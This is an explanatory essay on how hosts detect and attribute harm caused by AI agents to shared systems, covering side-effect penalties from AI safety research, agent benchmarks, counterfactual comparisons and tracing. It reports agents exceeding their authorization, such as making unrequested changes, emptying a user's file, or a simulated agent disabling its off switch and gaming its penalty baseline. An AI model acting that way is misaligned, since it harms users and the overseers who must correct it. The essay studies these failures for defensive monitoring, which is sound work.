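GitHub's separate measures for merges, reviews and comments can reveal failures that a combined success rate would hide. If a service handles 100,000 reads a minute, of which 50 fail, and 500 merges, of which 250 fail, the combined success rate is still 99.7%, but the success rate for merges is only 50%.

Error rates can differ between operations during the same outage. In the August 17 GitHub outage, about 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak, but the error rate for downloads of project files was about 50%, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*.

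Separate failure rates wouldn't have caught the faulty merges in April, because GitHub counted those merges as successful. The more relevant change came on August 21, when GitHub's automatic detection of serious incidents began combining signals from customer support with telemetry, the measurements that its systems collect automatically. Had it done so in April, an engineer might have noticed the bug sooner.

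User reports and operator reports can each reveal problems that the other misses, so Talluri and colleagues collected both for their archive of cloud failures. But people report a problem only after they notice it and suspect the host. A billing team that blames its own latest release may never contact the database team, and a small neighboring system produces few complaints even when its service has stopped.

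GitHub hasn't published how much faster it now detects incidents. Its monthly reports list five incidents in August, two in September and eight in October, but these counts don't measure the improvement, because better detection can increase the number of incidents a company finds.

### The day of the backlog, minute by minute

Suppose the record-cleaning agent starts its first worker at 10:00 and another every 30 seconds. Each worker takes three connections, and billing and the other services use 65. The host raises an alarm when 90% of the pool is in use or when any client has to wait, and checks both every few seconds. Billing calculates its p99 once a minute.

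| Time | What happens | Which measurement changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | The ninth worker brings the pool to 92 connections | Pool use passes 90% |
| 10:05:30 | The twelfth worker brings demand to 101 | The first client waits for a connection |
| 10:07:00 | The fifteenth worker brings demand to 110 | More clients wait |
| 10:08:00 | Billing finishes measuring the previous minute | Billing's p99 has reached 1,400 milliseconds |
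| About 10:42 | The host has sent 35 test requests through the pool, one a minute | It is slightly more likely than not that at least one was slow |

The pool alarm goes off four minutes before billing's, but it is weak evidence of harm because no clients are waiting yet at 92 connections. If billing normally uses 55 connections at the end of the month, the same alarm would go off even with the agent at its usual 10. Once clients are waiting, the pool is too small for demand, and billing's p99 latency shows that the shortage affects a neighboring system. Whether 1,400 milliseconds is unusual for that day depends on the baseline.

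The uptime check and the agent's success rate never change, and the data rules pass if the merges are correct. A different kind of damage would change the order. If the agent held a lock on a customer's row, the pool could be half empty, and the list of blocked sessions would give the earliest warning. If the agent merged the wrong people, only the data checks or a customer would reveal the mistake.

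### Cost and privacy

Detailed monitoring takes money and staff. Google reports that a team of 10 to 12 engineers typically has one or two who work mainly on monitoring, and that collecting measurements every second and storing them can be very expensive. Records for each client can also reveal private activity, such as when a person works, which customers a company looks up or how often a clinic opens a patient's file.

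The usual answer to concerns about overhead is to store counts instead of every request. A database that sorts response times for each of 50 clients into ten ranges would store 720,000 counts a day at one set per minute, while logging every request at 1,000 a second would create 86.4 million records. The host can also add detail only where it is useful, and Google recommends considering whether to remove any measurement that no alarm or dashboard uses. Panorama's slowdown could reach 18% without grouping successful observations.

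This plan works well for a company's own database, but a website with a million clients would need 14.4 billion counts a day. The website would have to group clients or measure only a sample, and could then miss a small neighbor.

Counts also help with privacy, since a host can detect a slow service without reading the contents of its queries. The host can replace client names with codes, restrict who can look up the codes, and delete detailed records after a short time. It can also let each neighbor see only its own figures. Timing can still reveal who a client is, for example when only one client is active at 2 a.m.

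Deleting records quickly also makes slow damage harder to investigate. A week of detailed logs is enough to investigate the overloaded connection pool, but a customer might not notice a wrong merge until a month later. The host could keep records of changes to customer data for longer while deleting the timing of ordinary reads. This would preserve the evidence needed for repairs without keeping a history of everything each client looked at.

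## Comparing the result with what would have happened anyway

On the day of the backlog, billing's p99 latency is 1,400 milliseconds instead of its usual 200. The difference of 1,200 milliseconds is the agent's effect only if latency would have stayed at 200 without the agent. Nobody can check that directly, because the agent was running that day and latency without it was never observed.

AI safety researchers worked on a version of this problem before language-model agents were common. They wanted agents to change only what their task required, so they needed a way to measure unrequested change. Their formulas don't work on a live database, but the mistakes they discovered are easy to repeat with ordinary monitoring data.

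### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require, as one of five research problems. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

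The agents in this research were mostly small programs trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent for any change to its environment. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one general penalty might work for many agents.

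Deciding what counts as change is the difficulty. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan is either constantly changing or not changing at all, depending on how the designer describes it. Similarly, after the record-cleaning agent has done a good day's work, comparing individual rows would show thousands of changes, while comparing the total that customers owe should show none.

They also considered penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings. The best-known measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives an agent no more influence than a light switch, because each offers only two choices.

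### Three baselines and how each one fails

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts, a baseline and a measure of how far the actual state is from it:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty should be small enough that an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that a robot won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

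The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and the dish isn't in its way. Once the customer eats the sushi, the restaurant can never return to its starting state, and the penalty counts this change against the agent. With either of the two main deviation measures they tested, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt so the customer couldn't eat it.

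The billing system slows down at the end of each month. If an agent starts just before then, someone who compares billing latency before and after the start will wrongly attribute the month-end slowdown to the agent.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline fails in another test, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

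Researchers call this offsetting, and it isn't always bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door offsets the agent's earlier action, and we would want the agent to do it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that one step. The agent receives only one penalty for moving the vase, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

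A comparison made immediately after each action misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls and breaks, the baseline also includes a vase on the belt, so the fall looks like something that would have happened anyway. To catch these effects, the designer has to simulate the future with and without the action and compare the two.

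Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The agent therefore gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

### Relative reachability

The second part of the penalty is the measure of deviation. An early idea was to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the agent can't return to the baseline in either case.

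Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent can no longer reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

R is the reachability of one state from another. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from one to the other at all and 0 if it can't. Because of the "max", the penalty rises when the agent loses access to a state but doesn't fall when it gains access to one.

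Suppose the record-cleaning agent has two customer records, and only three states are possible: the records are separate (A), merged with the originals saved (B), or merged with the originals deleted (C). The baseline is A, from which the agent can reach all three states. From B it can restore the originals, so it can still reach all three, and the deviation is 0. From C it can reach only C, so it has lost two of the three states, and the deviation is 2/3.

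A discounted version also accounts for how many steps it takes to reach a state. If R is 1 for the current state and 0.9 for a state one step away, merging with the originals saved now produces a small deviation of (1 − 0.9) / 3, or about 0.03, because A has gone from 0 steps away to 1. For C, the deviation is (1 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63, because R falls from 1 to 0 for A and from 0.9 to 0 for B.

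The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. If each of ten pairs of records can be in three states, the whole system has 59,049 possible states (3¹⁰), and comparing every state with every other takes about 3.5 billion comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure isn't practical for anything more complex than their small grids.

### Attainable utility preservation

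Turner and colleagues measured lost opportunities in a different way. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Q is the total reward the agent could expect on one of the extra goals if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The scale is the sum of Q(doing nothing) over all the goals, and λ sets the strictness, as β did before. With three invented goals and a λ of 0.67, which is Turner and colleagues' default, the merge works out as follows:

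| | Do nothing | Merge, save originals | Merge, delete originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for sending correct invoices | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Q for restoring last month's records | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Q for keeping disk space free | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Penalty ÷ scale of 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The penalty leads the agent to save the originals, which it would otherwise delete because saving them takes extra time and earns slightly less.

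Deleting the originals also frees disk space, and the formula penalizes that gain as much as a loss of the same size. It penalizes gains because disabling its own off switch would leave an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

The extra goals can be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues usually generated 30 this way, and found in one test that five were enough. An action such as wedging a crate into a corner makes so many goals harder that a small random set will usually include some of them.

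The full version of the method passed all five of the small grid puzzles used to test it. With the starting state as the baseline instead of the stepwise one, the agent interfered with a moving pallet, and with the inaction baseline it put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the off switch.

### SafeLife

These puzzles had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing them in others. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its score, and the test measures whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to.

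A small disturbance in the Game of Life can spread a long way, and some levels contain cells that create new life at random, so two runs may end differently even without an agent. Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and compare how often each cell is alive rather than comparing single final states. Even so, two runs without any agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells. Measured side effects are therefore hard to attribute to an agent unless they are clearly larger than that.

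*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single extra goal that a program generated from random exploration. It compared the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
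| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns near randomly spawning cells | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but the agent still caused between a quarter and three quarters of the usual damage. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels. With a much stricter penalty, the agent stopped moving.

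They also tried a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state. On two of the three tasks without random cells, it prevented more side effects than their own method did, though the agent earned less reward. In the levels with randomly spawning cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, because the grid kept changing regardless of what it did, much as a busy production database does.

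### Counting what other agents can still do

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself could still do, so they have a serious gap in detecting harm to other systems. When the record-cleaning agent takes 45 of the 100 database connections, it loses none of its own options, but billing has to wait.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead added other agents' rewards to the acting agent's own:

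total reward = own reward + α × expected reward of the others

In one experiment, two agents each need a key to enter a factory and build a box, but there is only one key. The first agent learns how to act, and the second follows fixed rules. The researchers vary α, which sets how much weight the first agent gives the second.

| Value of α | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
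|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second agent gains 90, so returning the key is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90. If the first agent waits, it loses another 8 points and the second agent gains 8, so the first agent waits only if α is above 1.

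The selfish agent's own score was one point higher than that of the agent that returned the key. Anyone who judged by that score alone would have chosen the selfish agent, which left the other agent 90 points worse off.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried several ways of combining the interests of different agents. In one example, an agent can move a doll that six agents, including itself, want to play with. If the agent maximizes the average benefit, it moves the doll closer to most of them but farther from agent 6. If its formula counts only losses compared with the starting state, the agent leaves the doll alone. The second formula is closer to what a host needs, because faster service for five neighbors doesn't excuse an outage for the sixth.

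The method requires an estimate of what the other agents want and how well they can achieve it, and the paper doesn't explain how to get one. The method also has to put everyone's rewards on one scale, which may be difficult.

### What researchers have tried with language-model agents

The experiments above, from 2018 to 2021, used small agents in simulated grids. Researchers studying language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 have mostly still asked what would have happened anyway, but without using the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is an exception. It adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the extra goals with other models' assessments of an action.

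The more common approach compares what an agent changed with what its user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes. A program extracts all the changes the agent made and replays them in order on a copy of the starting state. It then checks separately whether the agent achieved the goal and whether the agent made any changes that weren't on the list. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

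The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question. Those tasks had no goal to miss, so every run on them counted as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs appeared clean but included an unauthorized change.

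The success rate was also a poor guide to which model was safer. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Both companies have since released newer models, so the gap between the two measures matters more than the ranking. The benchmark counts unauthorized changes whether or not they cause damage, and some, such as a comment on a ticket, may do no harm.

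*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly evaluates coding agents with one test for the task and another for a specific kind of damage. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends the contents of one file to another, without appending them again if the script runs twice. The agent solves this by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to touch. On average, the four agents tested completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage covered by the second test.

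These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers built the benchmark by having a model make small changes to ordinary tasks until a weaker agent both succeeded and caused damage. They kept the best 150 of the 1,046 resulting tasks. The result shows that stronger agents often cause damage on these tasks too. But each damage test checks for only one kind of harm, so an agent that passed may have broken something else.

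In both benchmarks, the researchers know the complete starting state and nobody else is using the system. This makes side effects easy to identify, but it also means the benchmarks can't test whether an agent slows down someone else's service, such as billing.

### Why the penalties don't carry over to live systems

An agent operator who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it with a different reward. The formulas could still be useful for measurement, but a live system lacks almost everything they need.

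The first thing missing is a full view of the system's state. A researcher can read every cell of a SafeLife grid, but neither the record-cleaning team nor billing can see the whole shared system. Any calculation would leave out whatever nobody in the team can observe, and external harm often occurs in those unobserved parts.

Many people and programs also change a live system at the same time. Lindner and colleagues warn that if an environment is very sensitive to small disturbances, every action produces a state very different from the baseline. A strict penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, and a loose one can't distinguish serious harm from ordinary variation.

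Even a perfect comparison with inaction can fail to attribute harm to any agent when several are involved. Suppose a disk has 500 GB free and two agents each try to write 600 GB to it. The disk would have filled up even if only one of them had run, so when each agent is assessed separately, neither made a difference to whether it filled up.

Detecting delayed effects requires a simulator that runs far enough ahead, which could mean a month for wrongly merged customer records. Turner and colleagues' simulations also assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. Under this method, opening a database transaction would look very harmful, because the simulated agent would never close it. Once the transaction is open, though, leaving it open would count as harmless, because doing nothing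 would also leave it open.

Finally, a host can't rerun a day at the company without the agent, the way the SafeLife researchers could rerun a copied level. It has to estimate what would have happened from measurements of the real system, and there are several practical ways to do so.

### Comparing data before and after

For stored data, the host can take snapshots before and after the run, list the differences and cross off the ones the agent had permission to make. Suppose the record-cleaning agent reports 4,000 merges, each of which should remove one record, but the second snapshot is missing 4,012. The host's change log shows that customer service staff deleted nine of the extra 12 during the day and that the agent's account deleted the other three.

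Without a log of who made each change, the host would be using the starting-state baseline and would blame the agent for all 12 changes. Snapshots also miss changes that were undone before the next snapshot and anything that happened outside the database, such as an email the agent sent.

A before-and-after comparison works well for data because a record normally stays the same until somebody changes it. Latency goes up and down all day anyway, so the comparison isn't enough on its own to show an agent's effect.

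### Dry runs

In a dry run, the agent or its tools work out which changes a command would make without making them. Dry runs are most useful for commands that might affect more targets than intended. If a user asks an agent to stop one evaluation and the dry run lists thirty, a person or a simple rule can block the command before anybody loses work.

Agents don't always benefit from seeing such a list themselves. In a trial on 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* compared showing the agent a preview of each change with requiring it to ask for confirmation first. The confirmation rule reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of tasks in which the agents achieved the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. The preview reduced task completion less, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes in only one model.

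A dry run on a copy of the database can't reveal a slowdown in billing, because billing doesn't use the copy. A dry run on the live database can itself slow billing down. One common method is to make the changes inside a transaction and then cancel it, but the transaction locks every row it changes until it ends. A dry run of 4,000 merges could therefore hold up billing while everyone assumes the dry run is harmless.

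### Undoing a change that made things worse

When a dry run isn't possible, the operator can make a change, check the result and undo it if the system is worse. Undoing requires a record of what the agent did. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes software that logs each action's time, source, destination and completion status. It also records the dependencies between steps, so that when a step fails, the software can roll back or replan the affected steps instead of the whole run.

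*STRATUS* (2025) applies the idea to agents that repair cloud services. Under its central rule, transactional no-regression, the system treats a group of repair commands as one transaction and compares the health of the service before and after it. If the service is worse afterward, the system undoes the whole group so that the failed repair doesn't add a second fault, and the agents try something else.

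STRATUS's success rate at repairing broken cloud services was at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, across several models. This suggests that the ability to undo mistakes helps an agent do its job, so operators have a reason to want it even if they never think about neighboring systems. But the success rate doesn't measure how often the agents harmed other services or how much of that harm the rule prevented.

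The rule also depends on what the health check covers. If it covers only the service under repair, a change that fixes that service but slows down billing will pass. The rule also compares the system with its state just before the repair, so it has the same weakness as the starting-state baseline. The system may undo a good repair because traffic happened to rise during it, or keep a bad one because traffic happened to fall.

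Some actions can't be undone. When the repair agent described earlier restarts a slow service at a bad moment, the waiting clients have already sent their requests by the time a check finds that the connection pool is full.

### Releasing an agent gradually

Engineers often release new software to a small share of users or traffic and compare the results before releasing it more widely. An operator can test an agent this way, but shared resources make the comparison harder.

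Suppose the record-cleaning agent starts with 5% of customers, and the team compares billing's latency for those customers with its latency for the other 95%. All of billing's requests share one pool of connections. If the agent uses up those connections, both groups slow down equally, and the comparison shows no effect. To detect the effect, the host would have to give the 5% their own database and pool, and let the agent use only those. Then the other 95% would show what happens without the agent, and any harm would be limited to the 5%.

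Damage may also be absent at a small scale. In the running example, no client has to wait for a connection until the agent starts its twelfth worker. A team that tried one worker, found no effect and multiplied by 15 would predict no effect at full scale. Adding workers in small steps is safer, while watching both how much of the pool is left and whether anybody is being harmed yet.

### Switching the agent off for a while

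The most direct way to find out what happens without an agent is to switch it off. Doing this repeatedly at random times is much more convincing than doing it once, because something else may have changed at the same moment as a single switch-off.

Suppose the team divides four hours into eight half-hour periods and picks four at random for the agent to run. There are 70 ways to choose four periods from eight, so if the agent had no effect on billing, the chance that its four periods would be the four slowest is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. The random choice matters because if the agent always ran in the morning and stopped in the afternoon, the team would also be comparing mornings with afternoons.

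Comparing periods with the agent on and off only works if the agent's effects end when it stops. An overload that sustains itself will continue into the next period, and so will any scripts the agent left running. Billing may then be just as slow with the agent off, and the team would wrongly conclude that the agent wasn't slowing it down. The team can ignore the first ten minutes of each period, which helps when the effects fade quickly but not when a script never ends. Work may also pile up while the agent is off and make the next period unusually busy.

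Some agents can't safely be switched off at random. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway. Switching off an agent that approves customers' payments would also cause harm, so the comparison would mix that harm with any harm the agent does while running. The team could instead run a simpler program during the "off" periods. The comparison would then measure how much better or worse the agent is than the simpler program, which may be more useful to know.

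### Difference-in-differences

Often the damage has already happened, and nobody planned an experiment. The team can then look for a similar service that the agent didn't affect and use it to estimate what would have happened to billing. Economists use this method to study new laws by comparing places that adopted them with places that didn't. It is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the affected service − change in the comparison service

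In the running example, the company has a comparable service that uses another database.

| | p99 on a normal day | p99 on the day of the backlog | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 200 ms | 1,400 ms | 1,200 ms |
| Comparison service | 180 ms | 230 ms | 50 ms |
| Estimated effect of the agent | | | 1,150 ms |

The comparison service became 50 milliseconds slower without any contact with the agent, perhaps because the whole company was busy. If billing would also have slowed by 50 milliseconds without the agent, then the agent caused the other 1,150. This reasoning requires that the two services would have changed by the same amount without the agent, even if one is normally faster, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

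Nobody can observe whether the assumption held on the day itself, and it can fail in several ways. For example, if that day was the last of the month, billing might have slowed by 350 milliseconds even without the agent, while the comparison service, which had no month-end work, slowed by 50. The agent's real effect would then be 850 milliseconds. Comparing that day with the last day of the previous month would help.

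A less obvious problem is that the backlog and the slowdown may have the same cause. Suppose a sales campaign brings in thousands of new customers. They create duplicate records, which is why the agent starts 15 workers, and thousands of extra invoices. Billing would have been slower that day even without the agent, but the comparison service wouldn't have been.

The agent may also affect the comparison service. If both databases store their data on the same disks, the agent may have caused some of the 50 milliseconds, and subtracting all 50 would then make the estimate too low. If the agent also slowed the comparison service by 900 milliseconds, the method would report an effect on billing of only a few hundred milliseconds. The best comparison service does similar work to billing for similar customers but shares as little equipment with it as possible, and those two requirements often conflict.

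The result can also depend on whether the team compares latencies by subtracting or dividing. If the comparison service had gone from 20 to 70 milliseconds, the change would still be 50 milliseconds, and the estimate of the agent's effect would still be 1,150 milliseconds. But if busy days multiply latency instead of adding to it, that service's 3.5-fold increase implies that billing would have reached 700 milliseconds without the agent, and the agent's effect would be only 700 milliseconds. It is best to choose a comparison service whose normal latency is similar to billing's, as in the table, where the two methods give 1,150 and about 1,144 milliseconds.

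The team can test the assumption by making the same calculation for each of the past 30 days without a backlog, when it should hold. If the results all fall between −80 and +90 milliseconds, the two services normally move together, and 1,150 is far outside the range of chance variation on those days. If they range from −900 to +1,000, the comparison service is a poor guide to billing, and the estimate is nearly useless. The check needs only data that most hosts already have, but it can't rule out a cause that appears only on backlog days, such as the sales campaign.

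## Tracing the damage to a particular agent

Difference-in-differences put the extra delay in billing's slowest requests at about 1,150 milliseconds. Attributing that delay to the record-cleaning agent assumes that nothing else was unusual that day. Other clients may have been busy too, so the host still has to find out which client caused the delay.

To attribute harm to an agent, the host can first use ordinary measurements to look for the client whose activity matches the harm. It then has to link that client to an agent, a run, an instruction and an operator, which requires records that somebody set up in advance. Without those records, the host has the name of an account but may not know whom to contact.

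### Finding the client with CPI²

Google runs programs from many teams on the same machines, where the programs compete for processor cache and memory access. *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google finds the program that is slowing another one down. The paper calls the slowed program the victim and the one responsible the antagonist, even when the interference is accidental. The system predates language-model agents, but its steps also work for other shared resources.

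Cycles per instruction (CPI) is the number of processor clock ticks a program needs for each instruction it completes. When a neighbor pushes a program's data out of the cache, the processor spends more ticks waiting for memory, so the program's CPI rises. In part of Google's web search, CPI and response time had a correlation of 0.97.

1. CPI² learns what is normal. Most programs at Google run as many nearly identical copies, so the system can calculate the average CPI and its standard deviation across them, separately for each type of processor. It samples every copy for 10 seconds each minute, which uses less than 0.1% of processor time.
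2. It looks for outliers. A reading more than two standard deviations above the average is an outlier. For one web search program with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16, the cutoff is 2.12. About 5% of readings exceed the cutoff, so CPI² waits for three outliers within five minutes before it treats a copy as a victim.
3. It gives every other program on the machine a score, based on how well its processor use over the past ten minutes matches the victim's bad minutes.
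4. If a suspect scores at least 0.35, CPI² can throttle it, usually to a tenth of one processor for five minutes. If the victim doesn't improve, the system looks for another suspect.

The score starts at zero, and each minute adds or subtracts an amount:

if c > T, add u × (1 − T ÷ c)

if c < T, add u × (c ÷ T − 1)

Here c is the victim's CPI in that minute, T is the cutoff for an outlier, and u is the suspect's processor use in that minute as a fraction of its use over the whole window. The score rises when the suspect is busy during the victim's bad minutes and falls when it is busy during good ones. It lies between −1 and 1.

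Zhang and colleagues score suspects before throttling any of them, because throttling them one after another, though simpler, would disrupt many programs that weren't causing the problem. They throttle only batch jobs (background work such as processing video), and only to protect programs that have to respond quickly.

In one case, a victim shared its machine with 42 other programs. The top five suspects scored between 0.31 and 0.34, just under the cutoff. Engineers throttled one of them, a batch job, for about 15 minutes. The victim's CPI fell from about 2.0 to 1.0, then rose again when they lifted the limit. This second change is good evidence that the batch job was the cause, because a chance improvement would probably have lasted.

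In another case, nine suspects passed the cutoff. CPI² could throttle only one of them, a scientific simulation, because the others weren't batch jobs. The simulation had the lowest score of the nine, 0.36. Throttling it had almost no effect the first time, but the second time it lowered the victim's CPI from 1.6 to 1.3. CPI² had chosen the job that Google could slow down with the least disruption, and some of the other eight may have done more of the damage.

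Zhang and colleagues tested the method more widely by throttling suspects in about 400 trials. When the victim was a production program (one doing high-priority work), its CPI clearly improved about 70% of the time. In the remaining trials it got worse or changed too little to count. The median victim's CPI fell to 63% of its earlier value. The paper describes no comparison group of victims whose suspects were not throttled, so some of the victims that improved may have recovered by themselves. Still, a method that so often finds the right program among dozens is useful, especially when a mistake only delays a background job for five minutes.

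Interference was no more common on busy machines than on quiet ones, so a host that investigates only its most heavily loaded machines would miss much of it. CPI² can't detect competition for networks or disks.

### Scoring the record-cleaning agent

The same calculation works for the database pool if billing's p99 latency replaces CPI and connections replace processor use. Suppose billing's p99 normally averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, which puts the cutoff at 300. The agent starts its first worker at 10:00, as before, and a sales report starts at 10:06.

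| Minute starting | Billing's p99 | Agent's connections | Sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:04 | 200 ms in each | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | Not running |
| 10:05 | 400 ms | 33 | Not running |
| 10:06 | 900 ms | 39 | Running |
| 10:07 to 10:09 | 1,400 ms in each | 45, 45, 45 | Running |

The agent scores 0.41, above the cutoff of 0.35. A service that holds 25 connections throughout scores 0.16. But the sales report, which runs at a steady rate from 10:06, scores 0.76.

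The report did not cause the damage, because it reads from a separate copy of the database and never uses the pool. It gets the highest score because all its activity falls in billing's bad minutes, whereas the agent spent five minutes adding workers before any waiting began. The formula also compares each candidate only with itself, so a small job can score as high as a large one if its timing fits.

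More data won't necessarily correct the mistake. If the company's scheduler starts the agent at 10:00 and the report at 10:06 every morning, and the backlog lasts all week, the report will appear to be the cause on five days instead of one. The team could start the report at a different time each day to separate its effects from the agent's. It could also check which database the report uses, which would show within minutes that the report can't affect billing.

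The most direct test is to throttle each suspect in turn. If the team pauses the report for five minutes, billing's p99 latency stays at 1,400 milliseconds. If the team then cuts the agent to three workers, total demand on the pool falls from 110 connections to 74 and the waiting stops. The test can fail when retries keep an overload going after its original cause is gone, because stopping the client that caused it then has no effect.

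Sometimes there is no antagonist. CPI² once flagged a web service whose CPI swung between about 3 and 10, but no other program on the machine scored above 0.07. The service's work came in bursts, and its CPI rose whenever it had little to do. Google now ignores readings from nearly idle programs. Billing could similarly be slowed by its own latest software release, so low scores for every suspect are useful because they suggest the cause may be in the slowed service itself.

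### From a connection to a person

Once the host knows which client caused the harm, it still has to connect that client to somebody who can change what the agent does. In the running example, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Example | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | One of 45 open at 10:07 | The pool's list of clients |
| Agent | Record-cleaning agent | The database account it logs in with |
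| Run | Run 4817, worker 12 | The agent's own logs |
| Instruction | "Clear the backlog today" | The task system or chat where someone wrote it |
| Operator | Customer data team | The host's list of who owns each account |

The easiest improvement is to give each agent its own credentials, such as a separate database account. The host can then measure each agent separately and cut one off without stopping the others. Credentials that last for a single run are better still, because the login identifies the run.

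*AI-Auth*, a draft published in February 2026, proposes that agents use existing identity standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account. When an agent acts for a user, the draft requires systems to preserve the user's identity along with the agent's and record it in audit trails. Otherwise, the log of an agent that serves 500 employees might list all of their requests under the same name.

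A trace identifier, a random code that the agent's software creates when a run begins and sends with every request, links the records of different systems. Each service that receives the code writes it in its log and includes it in any requests it makes as a result. If the agent asks a customer-data service to update an address, and that service then queries the database, the database's login record shows only the service, but the trace identifier links the query to the agent's run.

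A simple form of tracing works in PgBouncer without new software. The agent can put its run number in the application name it sends when it connects, and the host will see that number beside each waiting client. But a client can send any application name, whereas it needs the right password to log in. Hosts should therefore use credentials to establish who connected, and trace identifiers, such as the run number, to find out what that client was doing.

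Traces are much easier to combine if everyone uses the same labels. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logs, traces and measurements, is developing labels for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model it uses and the conversation it belongs to. It also defines separate records for starting an agent and running a tool.

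The conventions don't guarantee a complete chain. They require many of the identifying fields only when the information is available, and recording the messages sent to the agent is optional. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without containing any instructions, which protects private conversations but leaves an investigator without an explanation for the 15 workers. Services also commonly keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so a host that keeps 1% of them has probably discarded the trace it needs.

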